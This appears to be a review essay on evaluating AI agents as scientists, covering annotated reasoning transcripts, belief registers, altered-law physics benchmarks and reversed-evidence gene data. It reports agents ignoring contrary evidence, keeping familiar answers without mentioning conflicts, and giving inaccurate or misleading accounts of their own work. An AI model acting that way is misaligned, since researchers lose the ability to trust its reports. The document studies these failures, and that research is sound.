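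Early commitment may be common despite these low rates, because an agent can test a law repeatedly and still commit to it too early. In the oscillator world, Claude Opus 4.7 did this by testing its steady 1/r force at shorter and shorter times. That run would better match a pattern in which the agent keeps its hypothesis and adjusts its tests, which occurred in 13, 17 and 4 percent of the three models' transcripts. Ríos-García and colleagues classify this pattern as productive in a table, but in their text they classify it as a breakdown, a way of rescuing a theory. Either classification may be right in a given case. The graph records which hypothesis a test addresses, but not whether a rival hypothesis would have predicted a different result.

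### What the main figures count

The main figures are shares of 626 annotated transcripts, not of the 25,000 runs. (Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the number as 619.)

| Pattern occurs in the transcript | All (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
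| No hypothesis revised at any point | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Contradiction left standing | not given | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

The figures for single models come from a table in the appendix. The text of the appendix gives very different figures, such as revision after refutation in only 4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts, but the table fits the overall results better.

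A transcript counts toward the 68 percent if the agent ignored evidence at least once, so longer runs are more likely to be counted. If an agent receives 20 results and has a 5.5 percent chance of leaving each one unused, 68 percent of its runs will contain at least one unused result. The annotating model also has to label everything a tool returns as evidence, presumably including a notice that a file was saved. This may be why the rate is highest where the agent follows a known procedure (82 percent) and lower where it must discover something hidden (60 percent). It may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, has the highest rate of the three models. The figure is a poor measure of how often agents disregard results that count against their ideas.

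Science News reports that the agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26 percent of the time, but that is a share of all transcripts, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent or its first hypothesis was correct. The agent made no revision in 71 percent of the transcripts, and in most of the other 29 percent it revised in response to contrary evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after refutation in 41 percent of its transcripts and left a contradiction standing in 23 percent, although both can occur in the same transcript. For GPT-4o the two were about equally common.

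It is also unclear what rate a good scientist would reach, because Ríos-García and colleagues did not put any human's notes through the same procedure. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the team, told Science News that human scientists revisit their ideas and change their minds as needed, but Wason's students often kept trying triples that fitted a rejected rule. Some steps counted as faults would also be normal in a laboratory. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred an acetyl group from one spectrum and then requested a mass spectrum. The annotating model recorded an untested claim because no experiment was aimed at the acetyl group. A chemist might well have requested the same spectrum, since a molecule's mass limits which groups it can contain.

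Ríos-García and colleagues make a better argument when they observe that human scientists work under peer review and replication. Other people can catch what one scientist overlooks, whereas an agent working alone has to catch its own mistakes.

### A model as annotator

One of the three models under study also annotated the transcripts. Three experts checked its work on 25 transcripts and agreed with it on 95.7 percent of the items. They agreed with one another on 92.6 percent, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.067. Kappa becomes very low when nearly all answers are the same, and the experts had marked nearly everything correct. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore prefer an adjusted value of 0.85, but this adds no information because it is essentially the raw agreement rescaled (2 · 0.926 − 1). The experts agreed that the annotations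 were mostly right but hardly agreed on which ones were wrong. One expert rejected about 13 percent of the arrows, while another rejected only one of 433.

A larger problem is that most of the faults in the table consist of missing arrows. Evidence counts as ignored if no arrow leads from it to a hypothesis, judgment or commitment, and a hypothesis counts as untested if no arrow leads from it to a test. The annotating model is instructed to leave out an arrow when it is uncertain, which keeps it from inventing connections, but each omission can make an agent look more careless than it was. The model may also miss connections between distant steps, because it reads only 20 messages at a time. The experts' check does not seem designed to catch such omissions, since the experts apparently judged the labels and arrows that were there.

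### Written reasons and what the agent does

Even a perfect annotator would have only the agent's text, which may not reflect what determined its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares this to a fitness trainer on the telephone who hears a client groan as if doing ten crunches but cannot know whether the client did any. Science News also reports that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still give correct answers. An agent might describe testing its hypothesis when the test played no part in its decision, or use a result without mentioning it.

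Tool calls are more reliable evidence than the agent's explanations, because they show what it did. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 molecules with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, which included the correct answer. The model wrote that it would go back to the list and focus on the methyl esters. It then simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which cannot have been on the list because its formula is C₁₆H₁₂O₂. Someone who read only the explanation would have concluded that the model was using the list.

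To find out whether earlier steps influence the answer, Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier run at the start of a new one and let the agent continue. They used tasks that agents solved in 20 to 80 percent of attempts. In tasks that involved identifying molecules or ions, replaying nearly all of a successful run helped, but replaying only one or two steps hardly did. Replaying all but the last one or two steps of a failed run reduced the success rate to 12 percent or less. In the machine-learning task, where the procedure is known, the success rate stayed at 40 percent or more even when the agent continued from a failed run in this way.

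This suggests that agents continued a wrong line of reasoning instead of starting again, as one would expect if they had committed to it early. But the replay contains experiments as well as thoughts, and the software runs those experiments again. In the ion task, this uses up part of a limited sample, so the agent may also have failed because it had too little left to test. An evaluator can better isolate the influence of evidence by changing only the evidence and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

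### Models, agent designs and correct answers

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these failures come from the model and that a better agent design alone cannot fix them. In their statistical analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounts for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success and the agent design for 1.5 percent. But this analysis does not measure how agents reason. All the annotated transcripts come from ReAct, because only that design contains explicit reasoning steps, so the graphs cannot show whether reasoning patterns differ between designs.

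The 1.5 percent is also an average, which obscures a large effect on one model. The analysis assumes that switching designs affects every model equally, but gpt-oss-120b scored 0.00 for building surfaces with ReAct and 1.00 with the other design. Formatting errors, such as missing closing tags, affected 41 percent of its transcripts. Its reasoning graphs therefore come from a design in which it could barely operate the tools.

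Two experts separately annotated 773 transcripts covering both designs for two of the models. How often they marked an answer as submitted without sufficient justification depended more on the model than on the design. They did so 19 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ReAct and 26 times with the other design, compared with 57 and 76 times for GPT-4o.

The main figures combine runs with correct and incorrect answers, so they do not show whether ignoring evidence leads to mistakes. The rate of ignored evidence is highest for the most successful model and in the easiest domains, the opposite of what one would expect if this measure captured a cause of failure. Revision after refutation was also most common in the most successful model, but three models are too few to establish a connection between revision and success.

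### A register of beliefs

Annotators would have to guess less if agents recorded their beliefs as they worked. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which requires agents to do this. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register, with the probability that it is true and a reason for that number. It can later change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below, and it shelves hypotheses that it cannot test further. The agent states all the probabilities itself rather than having the software calculate them.

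Takahara and Mizoguchi gave GPT-5.5 a fixed machine-learned model of the forces between atoms and asked it to find out which crystal structure the model favors for each compound in a family, and why. The agent proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses for each of three families and sometimes changed its mind. In one family, it lowered its probability for a plausible textbook explanation from 0.50 to 0.14 and for a refined version from 0.58 to 0.18, while raising its probability for a different idea from 0.45 to 0.83. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough.

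The agent's high starting confidence was mostly in ideas it had built from earlier results rather than in first guesses, which suggests good judgement. Entirely new hypotheses started at 0.35 on average, refinements of earlier ones at 0.70, and mergers of several at 0.81. The protocol allows the agent to refine or merge only hypotheses that have some evidence attached or have already reached a verdict. In each family, the agent also checked its final rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not examined when it formed the rule.

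Still, the values look too high for mergers. If a merged hypothesis makes four independent claims, each with probability 0.9, its probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Limiting each claim to certain compounds can avoid this, but a merger would not normally be more probable than a refinement of a single claim. The thresholds also make a confident hypothesis easier to confirm than to refute. By Bayes' rule, raising its probability from 0.7 to 0.8 requires evidence that is 1.7 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, while lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 requires evidence that is 9.3 times as probable if it is false as if it is true.

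Some confident hypotheses should fail even if the agent judges well. If each of ten independent hypotheses has a 0.8 probability of being true, all ten will be true only about one time in nine. The mergers share parents, so they are not independent, but a perfect record is at least a reason to look more closely at the tests.

The agent also decides which evidence counts, because a calculation can change a probability only if the agent certifies the result as trustworthy. Otherwise the register keeps the result but leaves the probability unchanged. In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 attributed the pull of invisible particles to noise and chaos. An agent using this protocol could do the same, but the register would clearly record it. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that an independent auditor could review the evidence. The auditor could also test whether the agent's confidence was justified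 by running the experiment most likely to refute each hypothesis with a probability above 0.7.

The protocol makes an agent's reasoning easier to follow, but whether it leads to better laws is unknown. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with one that plans its work without the register, in three runs each, but did not compare the quality of the final rules. The planning agent spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This contrast is partly due to the set-up, because attaching evidence in the register automatically counts as an update whenever the probability changes, and the planning agent has no register. Keeping the record also depends on the model. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses and carried out calculations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

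### Several structures for the same data

In *ASPIRE*, Derner, Kubalík and Babuška (2026) instruct an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol to produce several formulas with distinct structures for one set of measurements. The agent must explain where each structure came from and recommend one formula without seeing the test data. The measurements cover a wheeled robot, a motor-driven disc with dry friction, and the air pressure in a fermenter. In half of the 30 runs the agent receives a description of the system, and in the other half it receives only neutrally named columns of numbers.

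| Quantity predicted | Test error with description | Test error without | Physical structure with description | Physical structure without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's position (m) | 0.0430 | 0.0401 | 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
| Angle of the disc (rad) | 0.0417 | 0.0408 | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| Fermenter's pressure (bar) | 0.0232 | 0.0225 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |

The recommended formulas, shown in the table, predicted equally well with and without a description, so a test of prediction alone would not have revealed how they differed for the fermenter. The agent recommended a balance of inflowing and outflowing gas in all five runs with a description, and a cubic polynomial in all five runs without one. The polynomials needed 19 fitted parameters on average, compared with 5.6 for the gas balances.

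The agent had to deliver several structures in both versions, so that requirement alone was not enough to make it find the physical one. The version that described the fermenter gave the agent knowledge of the system but also included a request for a structure that physics could justify. We can't tell from these runs what requiring several structures adds, because the agent was never asked for only one formula. The agent also worked from fixed data and could not run an experiment for which its formulas predicted different results. Zhao and colleagues' method for DiscoverPhysics, which did raise explanation scores, combined rival laws with such experiments.

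Several formulas can still help with prediction. For the disc with a description, the best formula in each set had an average error of 0.028, compared with 0.042 for the recommended one. But Derner and colleagues could identify the best formula only by using the test data, and picking the lowest of several errors also favors formulas that did well by chance.

Researchers can use ASPIRE's logs to check how truthfully an agent describes its own work. Derner and colleagues compared the account of each recommended formula with the commands the agent had run. Claude Code made a first assessment, which they then verified. In 9 of the 30 accounts, one claim about how the agent had found the structure was inaccurate or unsupported. Some put two steps in the wrong order, and others reported a comparison without mentioning that it used only part of the data. These errors are small, but researchers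 can use the logs to confirm only what the agent did, not why it preferred one structure to another.

A correct account can also mislead someone who reads only part of it. In one formula for the fermenter, the agent listed a rate of 0.5 per second as fitted to the data. In its list of the formula's limitations, the agent explained that this value was the upper limit it had set to keep the numerical calculation stable. Anyone who read only the list of parameters would think the rate was a measured property of the fermenter.

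## Setting familiar knowledge against the evidence

When Derner and colleagues told their agent that its data came from a fermenter, it recommended a physical law, presumably because it remembered how engineers model such systems. Such knowledge is useful in research, but it makes test results harder to interpret. An agent that sees an orbit and submits an inverse-square law may have inferred the law from the positions, or recognised an orbit and recalled Newton's law from its training. Either way, the law and its prediction error would be the same, and quite possibly the agent's explanation would be too.

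To test whether an agent is relying on familiar knowledge or on the evidence, an evaluator can change the law or the data so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's answer changes.

### Equations that models already know

Many tests of equation discovery use textbook formulas, which appear many times in language models' training data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model on 100 formulas from a standard set named after the physicist Richard Feynman. The model's error fell abruptly within the first few attempts, as one would expect if it were recalling the formulas rather than searching for them.

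They tried to prevent this by rearranging the formulas. The average energy E stored in a driven oscillator of mass m is

E = ¼ · m · x² · (ω² + ω₀²),

where x is the amplitude and ω and ω₀ are the driving and natural frequencies. In the test, the model has to find the formula for m instead. Shojaee and colleagues made 111 such problems and left out any that a language model could solve without data. They also ran a baseline in which models saw only the description of each problem. GPT-4o-mini solved 7.2 percent this way, while the best system with data solved 31.5 percent.

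The protection did not last. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, October 2025) repeated the baseline with newer models, and GPT-4.1 solved 35.1 percent of the problems without seeing any data, more than the best system had solved with data. Rearranging a formula doesn't test discovery if the model can do the algebra. For the oscillator, o4-mini wrote down the energy from memory, averaged it over a cycle and solved for m.

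LLM-SRBench also contains 128 problems that combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as a chemical reaction whose rate depends partly on the sine of the concentration. The no-data baseline scored zero on nearly all of these. The highest score in any field was in materials science, where the best system found the right form in 28.1 percent of the problems.

Good predictions were much more common than correct forms. With one search method, Llama-3.1-8B predicted every test point to within 10 percent in about 88 percent of the materials problems, but it found the correct form in about 4 percent. These results are from early 2025, and the models were small even then, but they are a clear case of laws that fit well and have the wrong structure.

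### Altered laws in NewtonBench

Zheng and colleagues altered the exponents or operations in 12 known laws, including those of gravitation, refraction and radioactive decay, to produce 108 new ones. For example, gravity might weaken as r^(−1.5). They adjusted the units of the constant in each law so that the equation still made physical sense. Each law appears alone and inside two larger systems whose other equations the agent knows, which gives 324 tasks. The agent chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the output. Every model tested without data scored zero.

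When given data, GPT-5 found the right form in 72.9 percent of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.0 percent. GPT-5 scored 92.4 percent on the easiest laws in isolation, but only 29.9 percent on the hardest laws in the most complex systems. When Zheng and colleagues added a small amount of noise, at a level of 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy at finding the right form dropped by 13 to 15 percent. As they raised the noise further, it found fewer correct forms, but its prediction error stayed fairly stable.

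In some failed runs, the model submitted the familiar law. In one, a model without extended reasoning measured the force between two masses at distances of 4 and 8. The force fell by a factor of 2.83, which is 2^1.5. An inverse-square force would have fallen by a factor of 4, but the model submitted the inverse-square law anyway. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to calculate precisely, and GPT-4.1 found the exponent of 1.5 once it could run code.

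Gemini 2.5 Flash returned to the familiar law even though it could calculate. In ordinary physics, the heat needed to warm an object is m · c · ΔT, where m is its mass, c its specific heat and ΔT the rise in temperature. In the altered world, c is raised to the power of 2.5. The model found this exponent when working without code. In a run with code, its tests showed that the familiar formula failed. It tried squaring ΔT and then c, ran out of turns, and submitted the familiar formula anyway.

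Its average score also fell from 48.3 to 37.6 percent when it could use code. GPT-5-mini lost about 7 points, while weak models gained. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models use code to refine a formula too soon. Wiemann and colleagues suspect a similar early commitment in GPT-5.5. GPT-5-mini devoted 69 percent of its code to fitting functions and 2 percent to checking hypotheses. Zheng and colleagues also counted words such as "alternatively" as signs of exploring and words such as "confirm" as signs of settling, but they consider this evidence only suggestive.

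These scores are a year old, but researchers still use the tasks. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* runs them with Gemini models and Muse-Glimmer-30B. For current models, the nearest comparison is *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, which has one control scene with ordinary physics and 14 scenes that each change a single law. GPT-6 Astra named the laws correctly there in 19.0 percent of cases, far below GPT-5's score on NewtonBench, probably because the tests differ in difficulty. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that an agent in NewtonBench already knows the relevant variables, a limitation that Wiemann and colleagues also see in other benchmarks.

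NewtonBench's main results also cover only altered laws, so they do not show how much better the same agents would do on the original laws. An agent may fail because it prefers the familiar law or because the task is hard.

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) instead controls how much prior knowledge the agent receives. An evaluator can keep the complexity of a problem fixed, reduce the background information, and attribute a drop in success to the missing information. This measures how much an agent gains from correct knowledge. To find out what the agent does when its knowledge is wrong, the evaluator has to make that knowledge conflict with the evidence.

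### Famous worlds and their altered twins

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) pairs each familiar world with a twin that differs only in its law. For example, gravity falls off as r^(−2) in one world and as r^(−2.3) in its twin. For both worlds, the agent receives a table of observations in the same format, with neutral variable names, and must submit a law. It can analyse the table with code but cannot request experiments.

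The software then runs the submitted law to predict how the observed motion continues and, separately, what happens from new starting conditions. The law passes if its typical error on both predictions is no more than 10 percent of a scale fixed in advance.

The other check tests the form of the law. The software turns the submitted equation into a program, evaluates it over a fixed range of inputs, and compares the results with those of the true law after removing differences in overall strength. The two must agree to within 5 percent, and the exponent must be close to the true one. Equivalent equations therefore pass however the agent writes them. The check also avoids the disputes over wording that arise when a language model grades an explanation. However, the software could not read the equation in two of the 22 answers.

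Chauhan tested only one agent, built on Claude Code, so the results allow comparisons between laws but not between models. When the paper appeared, 22 of the 60 planned runs had been graded, 20 of them in altered worlds. The table leaves out two families that Chauhan excludes from strong claims.

| Family | Familiar law | Altered law | Predictions passed | Law recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force proportional to x | Force proportional to x^1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
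| Gravity | r^(−2) | r^(−2.3) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Resistance proportional to v | Resistance proportional to v^1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | sin θ | sin θ · (1 + 0.4θ), for positive θ | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

One excluded family concerns conserved quantities. The agent repeatedly found a simple conserved quantity that Chauhan had not intended the world to have, so the world was faulty. The other family concerns how bodies interact, and it was excluded because only one run in an altered world was complete.

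Crossing the two checks gives four possible outcomes, shown here for all 20 runs in altered worlds except the two unreadable answers.

| | Law recovered | Law missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions pass** | Verified recovery: 2 | Predictive alternative: 6 |
| **Predictions fail** | Unstable recovery: 3 | Failed discovery: 7 |

(Chauhan counts four verified recoveries, because that total includes the two runs in familiar worlds.)

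The drag runs account for four of the six predictive alternatives. Under both the true law and a linear one, a body slows smoothly until it hardly moves. Suppose the true resistance is proportional to v^1.6, and a linear law is tuned to give the right speed after one unit of time, when the body has lost just over half its speed. The predicted speed then never differs from the true speed by more than about 9 percent of the starting speed. In one run the agent's own analysis favoured an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent chose the linear law because it was simpler. The errors were 2.3 and 8.4 percent, so the linear law passed.

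Gravity shows the opposite pattern. Newton's formula for nearly circular orbits puts the farthest and nearest points 215 degrees apart when the exponent is −2.3, compared with 180 degrees under an inverse-square law. The orbit therefore rotates by about 70 degrees with each revolution, which is hard to overlook. In one run the agent used this rotation to reject the inverse square and estimated the exponent as 2.30. But predicting an orbit also requires accurate constants. If the calculated period is 1 percent too long, the predicted position is off by 18 degrees after five revolutions. Chauhan considers such accumulated errors a plausible reason for the three unstable recoveries but has not confirmed it.

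In four of the five gravity runs, the agent abandoned perhaps the most famous law of all, which counts against the idea that it simply repeats famous laws. In the drag run with the exponent of 1.54, it looks more like the agent deferred to a familiar law, but it could also be generally weak at choosing between candidates. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which draws 118 problems from current research, reports that agents often fail to submit the best of the laws they have proposed.

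Chauhan does not claim to have measured the effect of familiarity. That would require the matching runs in familiar worlds, of which only two were complete (both succeeded), and evidence that the observations could distinguish the laws. For example, doubling the amplitude of an altered spring's motion shortens the period by about 10 percent, but a table that covers only one amplitude would not show this. All five spring runs failed both checks, and it is not yet clear whether the agent or the data caused the failures.

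### Reversing the evidence in a data file

In biology, an evaluator can edit the data but usually cannot invent a new law. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, edited data from BAISBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions drawn from published single-cell studies. Each question comes with files that record how active each gene was in each cell. A simple statistic computed from these files could settle 22 of the 193 questions. The data did not support the official answer to four of those, which left 18.

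One question asks which gene served to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The official answer is PECAM1. The relevant statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value of the four options. Zhang and Li prepared three further versions of the data:

- In the neutral version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the answer unchanged.
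- In the withdrawn version, they deleted PECAM1.
- In the reversed version, they exchanged the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that the data now support PAX7.

They fixed the statistic in advance and recalculated it for every version. They also rewrote all the files in the same way, because an agent in an early trial had detected a swap by reading a file name left in a compressed file.

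An agent that works from the data should change its answer, or at least object, when the evidence changes. Zhang and Li's evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of runs in which an agent does all of the following:

- gives the official answer with the original data;
- changes its answer, or states that the data cannot decide, when the evidence is missing;
- gives the newly supported answer when the evidence points the other way.

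| Agent | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Follows reversed evidence (%) | Evidence-grounded accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (with Sonnet 5) | 100 | not run | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude agents in the first rows averaged 95 percent accuracy with data and 83 percent without. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 percent. The neutral edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so random variation does not explain the gap.

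The 41 percent probably understates how much the agents use the data, because the multiple-choice format required an answer even when the evidence was missing. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was absent and chose it as "the only option left". Ruling out the other three options is a sensible way to answer when one must be chosen. When the researchers added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57 percent of the runs with missing evidence and never with intact data.

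The same condition overstates how well Claude Haiku 4.5 did, because it sometimes changed its answer without noting that anything was missing. If agents must say explicitly that something is missing, every agent scores between 17 and 28 percent. Responses to reversed evidence are easier to interpret, because the data do support an answer. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61 percent of runs and kept the official answer in 30 percent.

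Agents that follow the evidence score worse on an ordinary benchmark, because its answer key stays the same when the data change. When one run followed the reversed evidence and another did not, the first got the higher official score only about 11 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A language-model judge that read the analysis along with the official answer picked the first run about as rarely, at 12 percent. When Zhang and Li told the judge that matching the official answer was not enough, the figure rose to 83 percent.

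### Hiding the names of the genes

Agents might keep the official answer because they cannot analyse the data or because they trust what they already know. To find out which, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with arbitrary codes in ten of the tasks, both in the files and in the questions. The measurements stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognise PECAM1 by its name. The table gives the averages for the three Claude agents.

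| | With gene names (%) | With codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94 | 91 |
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Follows reversed evidence | 58 | 93 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

The agents could therefore analyse the reversed data, but they often did not act on the result when the names were visible. One task remained easy without data because the models recognised the study from its description, but excluding that task hardly changes the overall results.

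Another comparison seems to point the other way, but it depends on very few tasks. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 62 percent of runs on questions they had answered correctly without data, and in 57 percent of runs on the other questions. If knowledge competes with the data, the first figure should be the lower one. But only three of the 18 tasks had answers that agents rarely knew beforehand. Agents always followed the reversal in two of these and never in the third, which permits a second reasonable analysis. Hiding the names is the better test because it compares the same tasks.

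Zhang and Li also used four problems with synthetic genetic data, where an agent has little to remember. In one, they swapped the patients' and controls' data, which changes the true difference from 2.40 to −2.40. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87 before the swap and −1.87 after it. The agent followed the evidence exactly, but it calculated the difference too inaccurately to earn any credit for either estimate.

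### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

An agent that keeps a well-established belief in the face of one odd dataset may be reasoning correctly. Astronomers would not give up the inverse square because of a single table from an unknown source. Chauhan expresses the balance with Bayes' rule. For a familiar law F, an altered law T and data D,

log [P(T | D) / P(F | D)] = log [P(D | T) / P(D | F)] + log [P(T) / P(F)].

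The last term is the starting preference, which the data have to outweigh. If the measurement errors are purely random, this doesn't take much data. Suppose an agent measures a force at distances of 1 and 2, with an error of 10 percent each time. The force falls by a factor of 4 if the exponent is 2, and by a factor of 4.9 if it is 2.3. If 2.3 is correct, each pair of measurements typically multiplies the odds in its favour by about 3. An agent that starts out favouring the inverse square by a thousand to one should be undecided after six or seven pairs, and should favour 2.3 by a thousand to one after about 13.

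More data of the same kind do not help if the whole file may be wrong. In one of Zhang and Li's tasks, the reversed data show RHO, the gene for the pigment in rods, as far more active in cones than in rods. Rods and cones are the two kinds of light-detecting cells in the eye. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that someone had probably mislabelled the column and answered "rods". If one file in a hundred has such an error and the chance that biologists are wrong about RHO is one in a million, a labelling error is about 10,000 times as likely as a mistake in the biology. This ratio is the same for a hundred cells or a million, because the labelling error would affect all of them.

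The wording of the questions also matters. The question about the hamstring tendon asks which gene served as a marker in a published study. PECAM1 remains the correct answer after Zhang and Li edit the file, so an agent that gives it has failed to follow the edited data but is right about the study.

Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust such data. But they reply that in most runs where agents kept the official answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed the data only slightly more often, in 67 percent of runs, when the reversal was biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, which gives little reason to suspect an error. These are good reasons to doubt that all the resistance is reasonable. However, the agents were not simply concealing the problem, since they reported that the data fully supported the official answer in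 only 13 percent of the runs where they kept it after a reversal.

Hiding the gene names does not show whether the agent's resistance was unreasonable either, because it keeps the agent from using its prior knowledge, and so removes any good reason to think that the file is wrong. The experiment shows that familiar names caused most of the resistance, but a careful biologist might also resist more when the names are visible.

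To answer the objection, a test would need to tell the agent what the data represent. DiscoverPhysics warns that the laws may differ from ours, which makes it much less reasonable to insist on Newtonian physics. In biology, the evaluator could ask separately what the file shows and what the agent believes to be true. An agent could then report that RHO is more active in cones in this file, but that it suspects a labelling error. If it answered "rods" to both questions, it would have misread or ignored the file.

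The evaluator would also have to show that the data were sufficient to tell the altered law from the familiar one. Chauhan plans to have a program fit both laws, with a penalty for the extra parameter, and to check whether the better one also predicts new cases. If even a program given both forms cannot identify the right one, the agent's failure is not evidence of stubbornness. The agent could also be compared with an equation-search program that has no built-in physics. If that program also chose linear drag, the cause would more likely be the data or a preference for simple laws than the agent's training.

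Finally, an evaluator can vary the strength of the evidence while keeping the underlying law fixed. Chauhan has planned 40 runs in which the agent sees progressively more of an orbit or a wider range of a spring's movement. An agent that weighs evidence sensibly should keep the familiar law when the data are weak and give it up as they become stronger. Only an implausibly strong initial preference for the familiar law would justify keeping it when the data clearly exclude it.

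## Testing a claimed law under changed conditions

To check whether an agent merely recalls a law, an evaluator can alter the law before the agent begins. The evaluator can also wait until the agent has claimed a law, then ask the agent to predict results under conditions it has not studied. The second test is informative only if the true structure and its rivals predict clearly different results under those conditions. The evaluator should first fit each rival's parameters to the original data, because almost any law, whatever its form, fails with badly chosen parameters.

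### What an evaluator can change

In the DiscoverPhysics world where space pushes everything outward, the net pull toward the centre is roughly

F = 8/r − 0.05 · r.

The first term comes from the central body and the second from space. Suppose an agent has experimented only at distances between 2 and 5, attributes the whole force to the central body, and fits F = 8.70 · r^(−1.16). Over that range, the power law stays within 4 percent of the true force.

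The simplest change is to try new values of the same variable. At a distance of 20, the true force is 0.6 outward, while the power law predicts 0.27 inward. New values expose a wrong dependence on a variable only if the evaluator varies that variable.

An intervention sets one variable and leaves the others alone. If the evaluator removes the central body, a particle at a distance of 5 is pushed outward with a force of 0.25, but the agent's law predicts no force. This reveals the mistake at a distance where the law had fitted well. Interventions reveal causes the law omits and effects it assigns to the wrong cause. They also separate variables that had always changed together in the agent's experiments.

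The evaluator can also change a rule of the system while the agent is watching, for instance by doubling the push to 0.1 · r. The agent's earlier law could not have predicted this, so the evaluator checks whether the agent notices the change and which part of its account it then revises. At a distance of 2 the force drops only from 3.9 to 3.8, and an agent whose law is off by 4 percent cannot tell that drop from its own error. At a distance of 12 the force changes from 0.07 inward to 0.53 outward. An agent that knows both terms can keep 8/r and replace the other one, but an agent with the power law has to start again. Changing a rule therefore identifies agents that get the total force right but split it into the wrong terms, as well as agents that keep using the old rule.

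### Telling muons from electrons

Steven Young Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, tested agents on new values in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. He gave them a neutrino physics problem for which he already knew a good answer. The problem runs in Geant4, a program that simulates how particles travel through matter.

The agent has to find out whether a muon can be distinguished from an electron using only the arrival times of photons at a single light detector in glacial ice. The charged particle passes 10 to 25 metres from the detector. It moves faster than light does in ice, so it gives off Cherenkov light, the optical counterpart of a sonic boom.

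A muon travels straight for 100 metres or more and emits light at a fixed angle. Only light from a short stretch of its track reaches the detector directly, and those photons arrive almost together. A thin tail of scattered light and light from electrons that the muon knocks loose follows. An electron sets off a shower of particles within a few metres, and the shower's light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. So the muon's signal starts more sharply, although the electron's shower is more compact in space.

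An observable is a quantity that one can calculate from the measurements. Eulig's preferred one is the early fraction,

f(W) = (photons that arrive within W nanoseconds of the first) / (all photons in the event).

With W = 1 and a distance of 10 metres, f averages about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The obvious alternative to f is σ, the standard deviation of the arrival times. At 20 and 25 metres σ is 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muons, but at 10 metres it is about the same for both particles. Most of the width comes from the thin tail of late photons, not from the length of the muon's track. Removing the latest 5 percent of the photons reduces the muon's σ at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds.

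### Right results with wrong explanations

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 twenty times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro four times each. The agents could request six simulations of 50 events before writing a report. A run counts as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's own data reproduce its result, but its explanation contradicts those data or claims more than they support.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini models |
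|---|---|---|
| Research question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five compulsory steps, including a critique of one's own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
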